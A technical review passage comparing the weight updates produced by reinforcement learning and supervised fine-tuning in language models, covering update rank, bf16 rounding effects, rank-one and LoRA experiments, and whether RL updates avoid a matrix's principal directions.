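Evidence from ordinary RL, without LoRA, also suggests that updates from separate runs are only weakly aligned. *To Mix or To Merge* found positive but modest cosines between updates, measured over the weights that both runs had changed. The cosines were highest between maths, coding and science. The researchers first compressed each update to 256 numbers by random projection, which gives each cosine a typical error of about 0.06, so small values are hard to distinguish from zero.

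Wu and colleagues compared pairs of released RL models that had the same starting point and were both trained on maths. The two updates were almost orthogonal in nearly every layer, so training on the same kind of task can still produce nearly orthogonal updates. They suggest that the randomness of RL leads separate runs to different solutions of the same problem.

*GRRR* (2026) found that the update from an RL stage was also nearly orthogonal to the update from the SFT stage before it, or pointed slightly the opposite way. When SFT and RL started separately from the same model, their updates were substantially more aligned. The alignment between two updates can therefore depend as much on where training starts as on the training method.

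Researchers also disagree about the practical effect of orthogonal updates. Kejian Zhu and colleagues added together updates from separate tasks, this time without LoRA, and found that the combined 1.5-billion-weight model kept 94% of the single-task performance with RL but only 65% with SFT. But when Wu and colleagues merged 7-billion-weight maths models, merging two RL models lowered their accuracy, while merging two SFT models raised it.

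## Full rank or low rank

Two updates that change the same number of weights can differ in rank, the number of independent directions they use. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of updates in four models, two trained with RL and two with preference methods. Each update had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the highest possible rank, so they described RL updates as sparse but full-rank. Later the same year, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, called RL updates approximately low-rank and reported that one direction per matrix recovers nearly all of the gain in reasoning. Both findings can be true because Mukherjee and colleagues counted the directions in each update, while Cai, Cao and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning gain a single direction recovers.

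### Exact and effective rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. If every row is a multiple of the same row, the rank is one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have a rank of up to 4,096. A singular value of 0.0001 adds one to the exact rank, just as a singular value of 100 does.

Effective rank takes strength into account. If an update has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the share of its energy in direction $i$ is

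$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The denominator equals the sum of the squared entries in the update, so energy measures the update's overall size. Several methods can turn these shares into a rank, and their results can differ widely. Suppose a matrix has 100 directions, one with a singular value of 10 and 99 with a singular value of 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
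|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of non-zero singular values | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | About 2 |

The top direction holds half of the energy, but the matrix still has full rank.

Real updates have a similar shape. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and compared the update with noise, using the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. In the SFT update, 97.3% of the singular values were at least 1% as large as the biggest one, compared with 99.6% for noise, so this count barely distinguishes the two. Other measures show a clearer difference. The update's stable rank was only 9.7% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise, and its top direction held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6%.

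The update therefore had a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released checkpoints. Mukherjee and colleagues counted directions, so their result mostly reflects the weak ones, while Cai and colleagues tested the strongest direction.

### How rounding raises the rank

Some of the tail comes from storing the weights in bf16. Suppose four weights start at exact bf16 values with the same spacing, and training computes a rank-one update. In units of that spacing, the update before and after rounding might be

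$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1.2\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Before rounding, the second row is twice the first. Afterwards, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank has risen to two. In a large matrix, rounding errors vary irregularly from entry to entry and can add a small component in almost every direction, so even a rank-one update could have nearly full rank in the stored checkpoint.

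Sparsity does little to prevent an update from having full rank. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only one non-zero entry per row but has full rank, and the RL updates in the 2025 survey changed hundreds of entries in a typical row. All of Mukherjee and colleagues' checkpoints were in bf16, so their rank figures of over 99% are weak evidence about the rank of the changes before rounding.

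Altaf estimated the size of the effect by simulating the rounding errors and finding the strongest direction they could produce. Any direction of the real update that is stronger than this "rounding floor" cannot come from rounding alone. In the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with separate SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints, only 3% of the directions were above the floor, although 92% passed the 1% threshold. The simulation probably overstates the rounding errors, because it adds an error to every weight and 52% of the weights did not change in this stage. Still, most of the directions counted with such a threshold could be rounding noise.

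### Effective rank with plain SGD

The optimiser also affects the rank of the update. *Do We Need Adam?* defines effective rank as the number of directions needed to hold 99% of an update's energy. In RL runs on two Qwen3 models, effective rank was 87% to 88% of the maximum with AdamW but only 24% to 26% with plain SGD. SGD with momentum gave about the same result as plain SGD, while RMSProp was close to AdamW, so the adaptive step size seems to cause the higher rank. The gap between AdamW and SGD was smaller for a Llama model.

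The AdamW figure is close to what noise would produce. The 99% measure would average roughly 90% for random matrices with the same shapes as those in Qwen3-8B. The measure is not very sensitive to a few strong directions, though, so the updates were not necessarily random.

The low rank of the SGD updates may partly follow from their extreme sparsity. Each changed entry can raise the update's rank by at most one. If SGD changes 0.01% of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it changes about 1,700 entries, so the update's rank cannot exceed 41% of the maximum. SGD changed enough entries in the smaller Qwen3 model to allow a much higher rank, so sparsity alone does not explain the low rank there.

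### How much one direction recovers

Cai and colleagues tested whether the strongest direction was enough to reproduce the effects of RL. For each weight matrix, they discarded the rest of the update and enlarged the top direction until it was as big as the whole update had been:

$$\Delta \hat W = \lVert \Delta W \rVert \, u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Here $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the top output and input directions, each of length one, and $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the square root of the update's energy. They added the result to the starting model and tested it on maths and science problems.

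Across RL-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families, most with 7 to 32 billion weights, the rank-one versions reached an average of 99.17% of the full RL models' accuracy. The share of the accuracy gain from RL that they recovered can be lower. For example, if RL raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rank-one model that scored 79.2% would have 99% of the full RL model's accuracy but 96% of the gain.

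The result also held outside maths. A 4-billion-weight model learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself. The full model then won 65% of its games against another language model, and the rank-one version won 62%.

One direction may be enough because the behavioural change is fairly simple. When Cai and colleagues had the starting model finish answers whose first 20 tokens came from a rank-one model, it performed nearly as well as the full RL model. The RL-trained model tended to open with words such as "Alright", so much of the gain may come from openings that lead to careful reasoning, which the starting model could already do.

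When Cai and colleagues tested the next strongest directions separately, several also improved reasoning, though by less than the top direction.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses "rank-1" in a different sense, to describe the path of the weights across many checkpoints, which it finds is nearly a straight line. If every weight moves steadily at its own speed, the path has rank one even when the update to each matrix has full rank. This makes later checkpoints predictable from earlier ones, but it does not show that the update to each matrix is low-rank.

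### The claim that SFT lacks this structure

Cai and colleagues describe the low-rank property as "completely absent" in SFT and distillation, but the MATH-500 results in their appendix are more mixed.

| Training | Average size of update | Share of size in top direction | Accuracy recovered by top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
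| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

The table lists shares of $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$, and squaring them gives shares of energy. The top direction held about 3.7% of the energy in the RL update and 0.6% in the SFT update, so even for RL more than 96% of the energy was in other directions. In random matrices of similar shapes, the top direction would hold about 0.06% to 0.25% of the energy, so the SFT update was also more concentrated than noise.

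The smaller the update, the more accuracy its top direction recovered. Recovery was less closely related to how concentrated the update was. Distillation on the teacher's text gave a more concentrated update than DPO or on-policy distillation, but its top direction recovered almost no accuracy.

The rescaling may explain this. For SFT, it made the top direction about 13 times stronger, which made it as large as the whole SFT update, itself roughly a thousand times larger than the RL update. Such a large change in one direction could easily damage a model. The same starting model scored between 57% and 70% on this test after only a tenth of its RL training, so a recovery of 2.5% probably means the rank-one SFT model had lost abilities it had before SFT.

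Cai and colleagues also kept the strongest 90% of the SFT update's directions but recovered only 46.8% of its accuracy, which is hard to explain by the update being spread over many directions. Altaf removed the weakest 17% of the directions from Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update. These directions held 1.1% of the update's energy, and removing them caused no measurable loss on 300 school maths problems. The two studies used different models and training, but Cai and colleagues' SFT result needs replication before anyone treats it as a general property of imitation.

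The SFT and RL runs also used different maths data and learning rates, with the SFT rate of 0.00001 being ten times the RL rate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that DPO and on-policy distillation also produce low-rank structure, which they attribute to on-policy data and to limits on how much the model can change.

### What one direction loses

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that the effective rank of RL updates "remains substantial". The singular values had one leading spike, then fell rapidly before declining slowly over a long tail. Almost all of the energy was in the tail, and the top direction had little effect until it was scaled up.

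Ye and colleagues also tried keeping only the top direction of the update during training. Every ten steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated update with its rank-one part and continued from there. The model earned much lower rewards on the training problems but scored only slightly lower on test problems. They conclude that the rest of the update partly overfits to the training rewards.

Outside maths, however, discarding the tail reduced performance. Ye and colleagues extracted the top direction from five finished models and tested general knowledge with MMLU, safety knowledge with SafetyBench, and instruction following with IF-Eval.

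| Model | MMLU, full and rank-one | SafetyBench, full and rank-one | IF-Eval, full and rank-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 74.3, 71.2 | 77.4, 73.2 | 78.2, 74.6 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 78.0, 74.8 | 82.3, 78.5 | 38.7, 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 86.5, 83.4 | 86.6, 82.2 | 53.4, 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 76.6, 73.9 | 54.9, 51.1 | 52.0, 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 61.5, 67.8 | 45.2, 66.1 | 60.9, 57.7 |

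The first four models lost about three points on MMLU and four on SafetyBench. The Llama model improved on both, but its training included two SFT stages as well as RL, so its top direction combines the effects of SFT and RL.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve abilities other than reasoning. The rescaling could also explain the rank-one model's lower MMLU score, since it pushes the model much further along the top direction than RL did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 74.6 on MMLU. The rank-one model scored lower than both the starting model and the full RL model, which suggests that adding the enlarged direction did some damage.

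Their theoretical explanation for the dominance of one direction is that the gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix, formed from the layer's input and the error signal at its output. This is equally true of SFT, so it does not distinguish RL from SFT, and averaging these gradients over thousands of tokens can produce a matrix of much higher rank.

### When a low-rank update is enough

RL might work just as well with a low-rank update even if unrestricted training produces a high-rank one. Researchers can test this by restricting the rank from the start. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025, did so with LoRA, whose two small matrices $B$ and $A$ change each weight matrix $W$ to

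$$W' = W+\gamma BA$$

With rank one, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. Rank-one adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full RL training when Llama-3.1-8B learned school and competition maths. On a larger set of problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, the learning curves were almost identical across ranks. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each method, so a poorly chosen rate for full training does not explain the match.

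The proposed explanation is that RL supplies little information. In SFT, the model can learn from every token of an answer, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit for the whole answer. In the competition maths experiment, about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each would supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for the Llama model has 3 million trained parameters, which is ample capacity for that much information. By the same reasoning, the information from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would also fit in a low-rank adapter.

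Low-rank adapters can be enough for SFT as well. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full SFT on small and medium datasets, although lower-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. The rank needed depends partly on how much information the training data provides, and RL usually provides less than SFT.

More capacity can harm RL training. *Structure Over Scale* (ICML 2026) reports that raising the LoRA rank past a threshold made GRPO training collapse at moderate batch sizes.

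Restricted training also finds a different solution from full training. Ye and colleagues compared rank-one adapters with the top direction of ordinary RL updates and found a cosine similarity close to zero, though the output directions were more similar than the input directions. So an adapter that works as well as full RL is not evidence that full RL found the same low-rank update.

### Training only 13 numbers

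Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest directions of the original weight matrix and learns how to recombine them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix. Training keeps them and the random matrices $P_i$ fixed and changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the adapter can have as few as one trained number for the whole model.

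Training 13 parameters by RL with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. Morris and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately at each size, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. But they used supplied answers for SFT, and they note that training on the model's own answers might give different results.

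Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the same untrained model scores 88.2% in another of their evaluations. The averages over six maths tests, most of them harder, are more informative.

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | Not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
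| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

An update of 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the full gain for the instruction-tuned model, and an update of 196 numbers recovered 87%. For the maths model, 196 numbers recovered only 29%, so the capacity RL needs depends heavily on the starting model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because an update with so few numbers makes it easier to prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new problems than on its training problems.

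Although only 13 numbers are trained, each one affects whole matrices, so before rounding, nearly every weight in those matrices changes slightly.

### Whether effective rank separates RL from SFT

Altaf's experiments show that concentrated updates are common without RL. With the same amount of training text, SFT on instructions, ordinary training on Wikipedia and training on code produced updates to Qwen2.5-0.5B with almost the same stable rank, between 9.3% and 9.7% of the maximum. Training on text with shuffled words gave 4.2%, and 0.9% in another small model. DPO gave 5.3% with real preference labels and 5.5% when half the pairs had their labels swapped, so the concentration did not depend on learning the preferences.

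In OLMo 2 1B, the stable rank of the update was 8.0% of the maximum for SFT, 1.2% for DPO and 1.3% for RL, which doesn't distinguish DPO from RL. The comparison with SFT is complicated by update size. The SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights, while the DPO and RL updates were each below 0.5%. Rounding affects these stages so strongly that Altaf draws no conclusion from them about preference training.

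Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce updates with a low effective rank when there is little to learn. In *Behemoth* (2026), fine-tuning a small model on a single edit to its knowledge gave updates in which fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that RL and imitation learning produce updates of different rank. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that RL made low-rank updates to the timestep modules of robot-control models, while imitation of demonstrations did not. These modules encode how far the model has got in generating a movement. The RL updates to these modules were also denser than those to the rest of the model, so low rank and sparsity do not always occur together.

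The best-controlled comparison is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models with rank-16 adapters, using the same questions, batch size and optimiser settings for SFT and GRPO at each of several learning rates. They measured effective rank by how evenly the energy was spread over the 16 directions. Effective rank fell during GRPO at every learning rate. During SFT, it fell at low and high learning rates but began to rise after about 25 steps at moderate ones.

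Two intermediate methods were tested to find why effective rank behaved differently in SFT and GRPO. One trained only on the model's correct answers, and its effective rank behaved as in SFT. The other used the same stored answers but subtracted the group's average reward, and its effective rank behaved as in GRPO. Since both methods trained on the model's own answers, the source of the text did not cause the difference.

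Liu and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which consistent gradients concentrate energy in a few directions and gradient noise spreads it among more. Subtracting the average cancels much of what the answers share, which in the model weakens the spreading more than the concentration.

This is good evidence that one component of GRPO affects effective rank even at the same learning rate. But the runs did not control for update size, and the adapters' rank was capped at 16. SFT updates also became more concentrated at the lowest learning rates, where someone inspecting the weights would most need to tell them apart from RL updates.

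Low effective rank on its own is therefore weak evidence of RL. SFT can produce it too, and almost always would if a developer merged a low-rank adapter into the weights. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would compare the stable rank of full SFT and RL updates of the same size, from runs with the same starting checkpoint, optimiser and number format.

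## Updates that avoid the principal directions

Effective rank describes an update without regard to the matrix it changes. Zhu and colleagues compared updates with the principal directions of the original matrix, which are its strongest. They report that RL barely disturbs these directions and tends to avoid the weights that they make large, while SFT disturbs them and targets those weights. Later measurements confirm the pattern in ordinary checkpoints, but the size of the updates and the rounding of bf16 weights may explain most of it.

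### Rotation and strength

An update can change how strong a principal direction is, where it points, or both. The small matrix used earlier has singular values of 3 and 1, and its principal direction lies along (1, 1), at 45 degrees. Adding 0.1 to all four entries raises the larger singular value to 3.2 and leaves the direction where it was. A different update turns the direction instead:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

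The singular values are now about 3.005 and 0.995, almost the same as before, but the principal direction has turned by about 2.9 degrees.

In a large matrix, researchers compare groups of directions. Let the columns of $U_{0,k}$ be the $k$ strongest output directions before training, and let the columns of $U_{+,k}$ be the $k$ strongest afterwards. The principal angles $\theta_i$ between the two groups satisfy

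$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\!\left(U_{0,k}^{\top}U_{+,k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. If all the angles are zero, the two groups span the same space, even if the directions within them have changed order. An angle of 90 degrees means that training has pushed a direction out of the group altogether. The same formula works for the input directions.

The normalised spectral shift measures changes in strength. It compares the lists of singular values before and after training:

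$$\text{NSS}=\frac{\lVert\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\rVert}{\lVert\sigma(W_0)\rVert}$$

Adding 0.1 to every entry of the small matrix gives a shift of about 0.063, while the update that turned the principal direction gives a shift of only 0.002.

### Principal weights and small weights

Angles and singular values describe a whole matrix. To see which individual weights an update changes, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each original matrix from its strongest directions alone and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. They also marked the smallest weights in the original matrix. For example:

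$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix} 8.5 & -0.6 \\ 4.6 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{rebuilt from one direction}\approx\begin{pmatrix} 7.7 & 2.3 \\ 5.7 & 1.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

If each mask covers half of the entries, the principal weights are the two in the left column, and the small weights are −0.6 and 4.6. The weight of 4.6 is therefore in both masks, while 5.5 is in neither because it is large but the strongest direction contributes little to it.

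Overlap is the share of the changed weights that lie in a mask. If training changes only −0.6 and 5.5, the overlap is zero with the mask of principal weights and 50% with the mask of small weights. A random update would overlap 50% with each, since each mask covers half of the matrix.

The curvature of the loss describes how sharply a model's performance changes as its weights change. Measuring it directly takes too much computation in large reasoning models, so Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a proxy for weights of high curvature. They base this on *Lift the Veil for the Truth* (2025), which introduced principal weights for use in SFT and found that disturbing them severely damaged reasoning.

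### Reasoning models, agents and preference-trained models

Zhu and colleagues measured rotation and spectral shift in models based on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model. In every case, including the 14-billion-weight pair that started from the same base model, SFT rotated the principal directions and changed the singular values much more than RL did. RL left the singular values nearly unchanged.

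RL changed principal weights less often than expected by chance and small weights more often. Some of the principal weights it changed were also small. When Zhu and colleagues excluded these, the overlap between changed weights and principal weights fell further.

The paper then examines six agents trained with RL for tasks such as web research, software engineering, planning and online shopping. The agents' weight matrices also had nearly unchanged singular values and only slight rotation, and their updates avoided principal weights. Two Llama models trained with DPO and SimPO showed the same pattern.

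The pattern also appears in models trained with DPO and SimPO, which can use stored answers, so it is less specific to RL with sampled answers and rewards. This part of the study included no new SFT models. It shows that the pattern is common in agents and preference-trained models, but does not test whether comparable SFT would lack it.

### Training only chosen weights

If RL avoids principal weights because changing them is unhelpful, training only those weights should give poor results. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model. They built each mask from the starting weights and froze everything outside it. The table gives the average score on four sets of maths problems.

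| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74.0% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst score at both points. It also moved the model's answer probabilities away from those of the starting model more slowly than the other runs did. Training the non-principal and small weights together came closest to full training after 500 steps and followed its path most closely.

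The differences are modest, though. After 500 steps, the non-principal-or-small mask beat the random mask of the same size by 1.5 points, but nearly all of that gap came from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. The small-weight mask did better than the non-principal mask at both points in training, but it also left more weights trainable.

Rounding could also slow the principal-only run. Principal weights tend to be large, so their changes take longer to appear in the bf16 values that the model uses to generate text. That run gained 1.6 points between steps 320 and 500, compared with 1.2 for full training, which fits a delay better than a permanent obstacle. A better control would be to train equally large weights that are not principal. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov also found that training a random 1% of weights can be enough, which makes it unlikely that RL depends on one particular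 region.

### LoRA and PiSSA

PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, tests the idea from the other side by making RL train the principal directions. In standard LoRA, the added product $BA$ starts at zero. PiSSA instead splits the original matrix into its $r$ strongest directions and the rest:

$$W_0=W_{\text{rest}}+BA,\qquad B=U_r\sqrt{\Sigma_r},\quad A=\sqrt{\Sigma_r}\,V_r^{\top}$$

PiSSA freezes $W_{\text{rest}}$ and trains $B$ and $A$, whose product starts as the principal part of the matrix. According to Zhu and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab had suggested that variants such as PiSSA might bring further gains in RL. Zhu and colleagues instead predict that PiSSA should not help, because it directs training towards the directions that RL avoids.

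Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA by training the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model for 200 steps, using ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001. PiSSA had no clear advantage on either of two maths tests, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed while LoRA stayed stable. A Llama model with 3 billion weights gave similar results at rank 64.

The lack of a gain agrees with their prediction. The collapses are harder to interpret, because the same learning rate can produce much larger changes with PiSSA. If a singular value is 16, the matching row of PiSSA's $A$ starts with a length of 4, compared with about 0.6 for a row of $A$ in a common implementation of LoRA. Before any extra scaling, an equal step in $B$ would therefore change the full matrix about seven times as much with PiSSA. Choosing learning rates that change the full matrix equally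 would separate the effect of direction from that of step size. A matching pair of SFT runs would then show whether the result is specific to RL.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the three-gate theory. It has three premises:

1. Each RL step leaves the model's answer probabilities close to what they were.
2. The structure of a pretrained matrix steers such a small step away from the principal directions.
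3. Bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so the regions that RL avoids appear untouched.

The argument for closeness treats an RL step as a mild reweighting of the model's own answers. If the model gives answer $y$ a probability of $q(y)$ and the answer earns a reward of $R(y)$, the target of the step is

$$\tilde q(y)\;\propto\; q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the current model. Suppose a quarter of the model's answers to the pens problem are correct, and $\beta$ is 1. The target raises the correct share to about 48% and keeps the wrong answers in the same proportions to one another. SFT may instead aim at a supplied answer that the model would almost never write.

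Zhu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step towards this target moves the model by at most roughly the KL divergence between the target and the current model. Clipping the probability ratios sets a similar limit when there is no KL penalty. If the divergence after a step is at most $K$, the change in any weight matrix satisfies

$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

up to a small correction. Here $\mu$ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the step moves the weights. A low $\mu$ means that the weights can move a long way with little effect on the model's answers.

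This premise holds for any small enough step, including an SFT step. Even if a supplied answer is very unlikely, one step at a learning rate of 0.000001 moves the model only slightly towards it. RL and SFT may still differ over thousands of steps, but the proof covers only one step at a time. Zhu and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model kept rising in a run without a KL penalty. The limit on the weights may also be very loose, since large networks often have directions in which $\mu$ is close to zero.

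### The rotation bound

The premise about steering rests partly on a standard result from matrix theory, Wedin's theorem. If $\theta$ is the largest angle between the $k$ strongest directions before and after an update, then

$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. The denominator is the gap between the weakest direction in the group and the strongest one outside it. A related result limits the change in each singular value to $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$. The exact theorem takes one of the two singular values in the gap from the updated matrix, but this makes little difference when the update is much smaller than the gap.

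For the update that rotated the small matrix's principal direction, the bound is 0.1/2 = 0.05. This allows a rotation of up to 2.9 degrees, almost exactly the rotation that occurred.

The bound does not depend on how the update was produced, so it applies equally to SFT, RL and random noise. It also allows updates that lie entirely in the principal direction. For example, adding 0.05 to every entry of the small matrix gives an update with the same largest singular value, 0.1, but it strengthens only the principal direction and causes no rotation. A small rotation is therefore compatible with a strongly principal update, and the bound does not determine which individual weights will change.

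In large matrices, the bound is often too weak to explain the small rotations that researchers measure. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 has singular values from 0 to about 2.6, with an average gap of about 0.0006. An RL update with the relative size and stable rank that Yu and colleagues report for DeepScaleR would have a largest singular value of about 0.015. The bound on $\sin\theta$ would then be about 25, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1.

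Actual rotations are smaller because an update spreads its effect over many pairs of directions. A random update of the same overall size would turn two neighbouring directions towards each other by only about one degree. An update ten times larger would turn them roughly ten times as far. The angles reported for RL and SFT could therefore differ widely just because SFT updates are usually much larger.

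The claim that pretrained structure steers RL away from principal weights depends on the overlap measurements and on the experiment with rotated and shuffled layers, because the bound alone does not support it. Rounding could also explain those results.

### The comparison with on-policy distillation

Shen and colleagues applied the same measures to their 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model after SFT, on-policy distillation and RL. They measured the angles using the 512 strongest directions and compared the changed weights with masks covering 30% of each matrix.

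| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles in a representative layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Normalised spectral shift | About 0.001 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00001 |
| Weights changed | 92.7% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Changed weights that were small | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

Overlap with principal weights was also highest for SFT, lower for distillation, and lowest for RL, and it was below chance for the last two. Shen and colleagues call on-policy distillation "relaxed off-principal" because it shows a weaker form of the pattern found in RL. They attribute this to the teacher's feedback on every token, which allows updates in more directions than a single reward for the whole answer does.

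These figures show that the measures can distinguish ordinary SFT from ordinary RL. The SFT run had larger angles and a larger spectral shift, but it was also longer and had a higher peak learning rate, and a bigger update would produce these differences under any method.

The small-weight overlap for SFT is also limited by how many weights SFT changes. If training changes 92.7% of the weights and the mask covers 30% of all weights, the overlap cannot exceed about 32%, even when every small weight changes. The measured 31.9% is almost at this limit, so this measure could not have shown a strong preference for small weights even if SFT had one.

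Small weights were more likely to change than larger ones under all three methods, and the gap grew as the updates became sparser. Based on the overall figures, SFT changed about 99% of small weights and 90% of larger ones, distillation changed about 83% and 31%, and RL changed about 68% and 11%.

### How much of the preference comes from rounding

Rounding to bf16 would produce this trend, because small weights need smaller updates to change their bf16 values. If the updates are large enough, nearly all weights change and the preference for small weights disappears.

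The earlier calculation of overlap between runs, which combines rounding with random movements, can estimate the size of this effect from the share of weights that changed.

| Training | Weights changed | Small-weight overlap, measured | Rounding and random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.7% | 31.9% | 32% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.3% | 53.6% | 54% |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 27.8% | 73.5% | 76% |

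The calculation requires no assumptions about rewards, curvature or principal directions, yet its results are within three percentage points of every measurement by Shen and colleagues. This suggests that the tendency of updates to fall on small weights gives little information beyond the number of weights that changed.

Principal weights are harder to model because the result depends on how much of a matrix's energy lies in its strongest directions. If the strongest tenth of the directions hold 30% to 40% of the energy, rounding and random movement would put about 4% to 5.5% of DeepScaleR's changes on the top tenth of principal weights. Yu and colleagues measured 5.3%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Rounding may therefore account for most or all of this avoidance too, since principal weights are usually large.

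The same explanation fits Zhu and colleagues' result for principal weights that are not small. Small steps are less likely to change larger weights, so excluding the small ones should reduce the overlap even if training neither favors nor avoids the principal directions.

The updates might still avoid principal weights for reasons besides rounding. Researchers could test this in existing checkpoints by comparing principal and non-principal weights of almost the same size. For instance, they could take all the weights between 0.020 and 0.021 in one matrix, where the bf16 spacing is constant, and check whether the principal ones changed less often. None of these papers reports such a test.

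### The same pattern, ordered by update size

The measurements by Yu and colleagues let us compare methods while keeping track of update size. The six runs below all started from the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model and are listed from largest update to smallest. Each mask covers 10% of a matrix, so the overlap expected by chance is 10%.

| Training | Update size relative to weights | Spectral shift as share of update size | Principal-weight overlap | Small-weight overlap |
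|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.83% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.72% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| JustRL, trained with RL | 0.50% | 41% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.12% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| DeepScaleR, trained with RL | 0.07% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 36.7% |

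The smaller a model's update, the less it overlaps with the principal weights and the more it overlaps with small weights. This pattern holds across both SFT and RL models. JustRL, for example, was trained with RL, but its update is close in size to the SFT updates and has similar overlaps.

DeepScaleR's spectral shift was about nine times smaller than that of the model trained by SFT on its answers, but DeepScaleR's update was also about eleven times smaller. Relative to update size, SFT changed the singular values slightly less than RL or distillation did. These ratios are rough because the update sizes cover the whole model, while the spectral shifts are medians across matrices. Still, they give no sign that RL preserves the singular values other than by making smaller updates.

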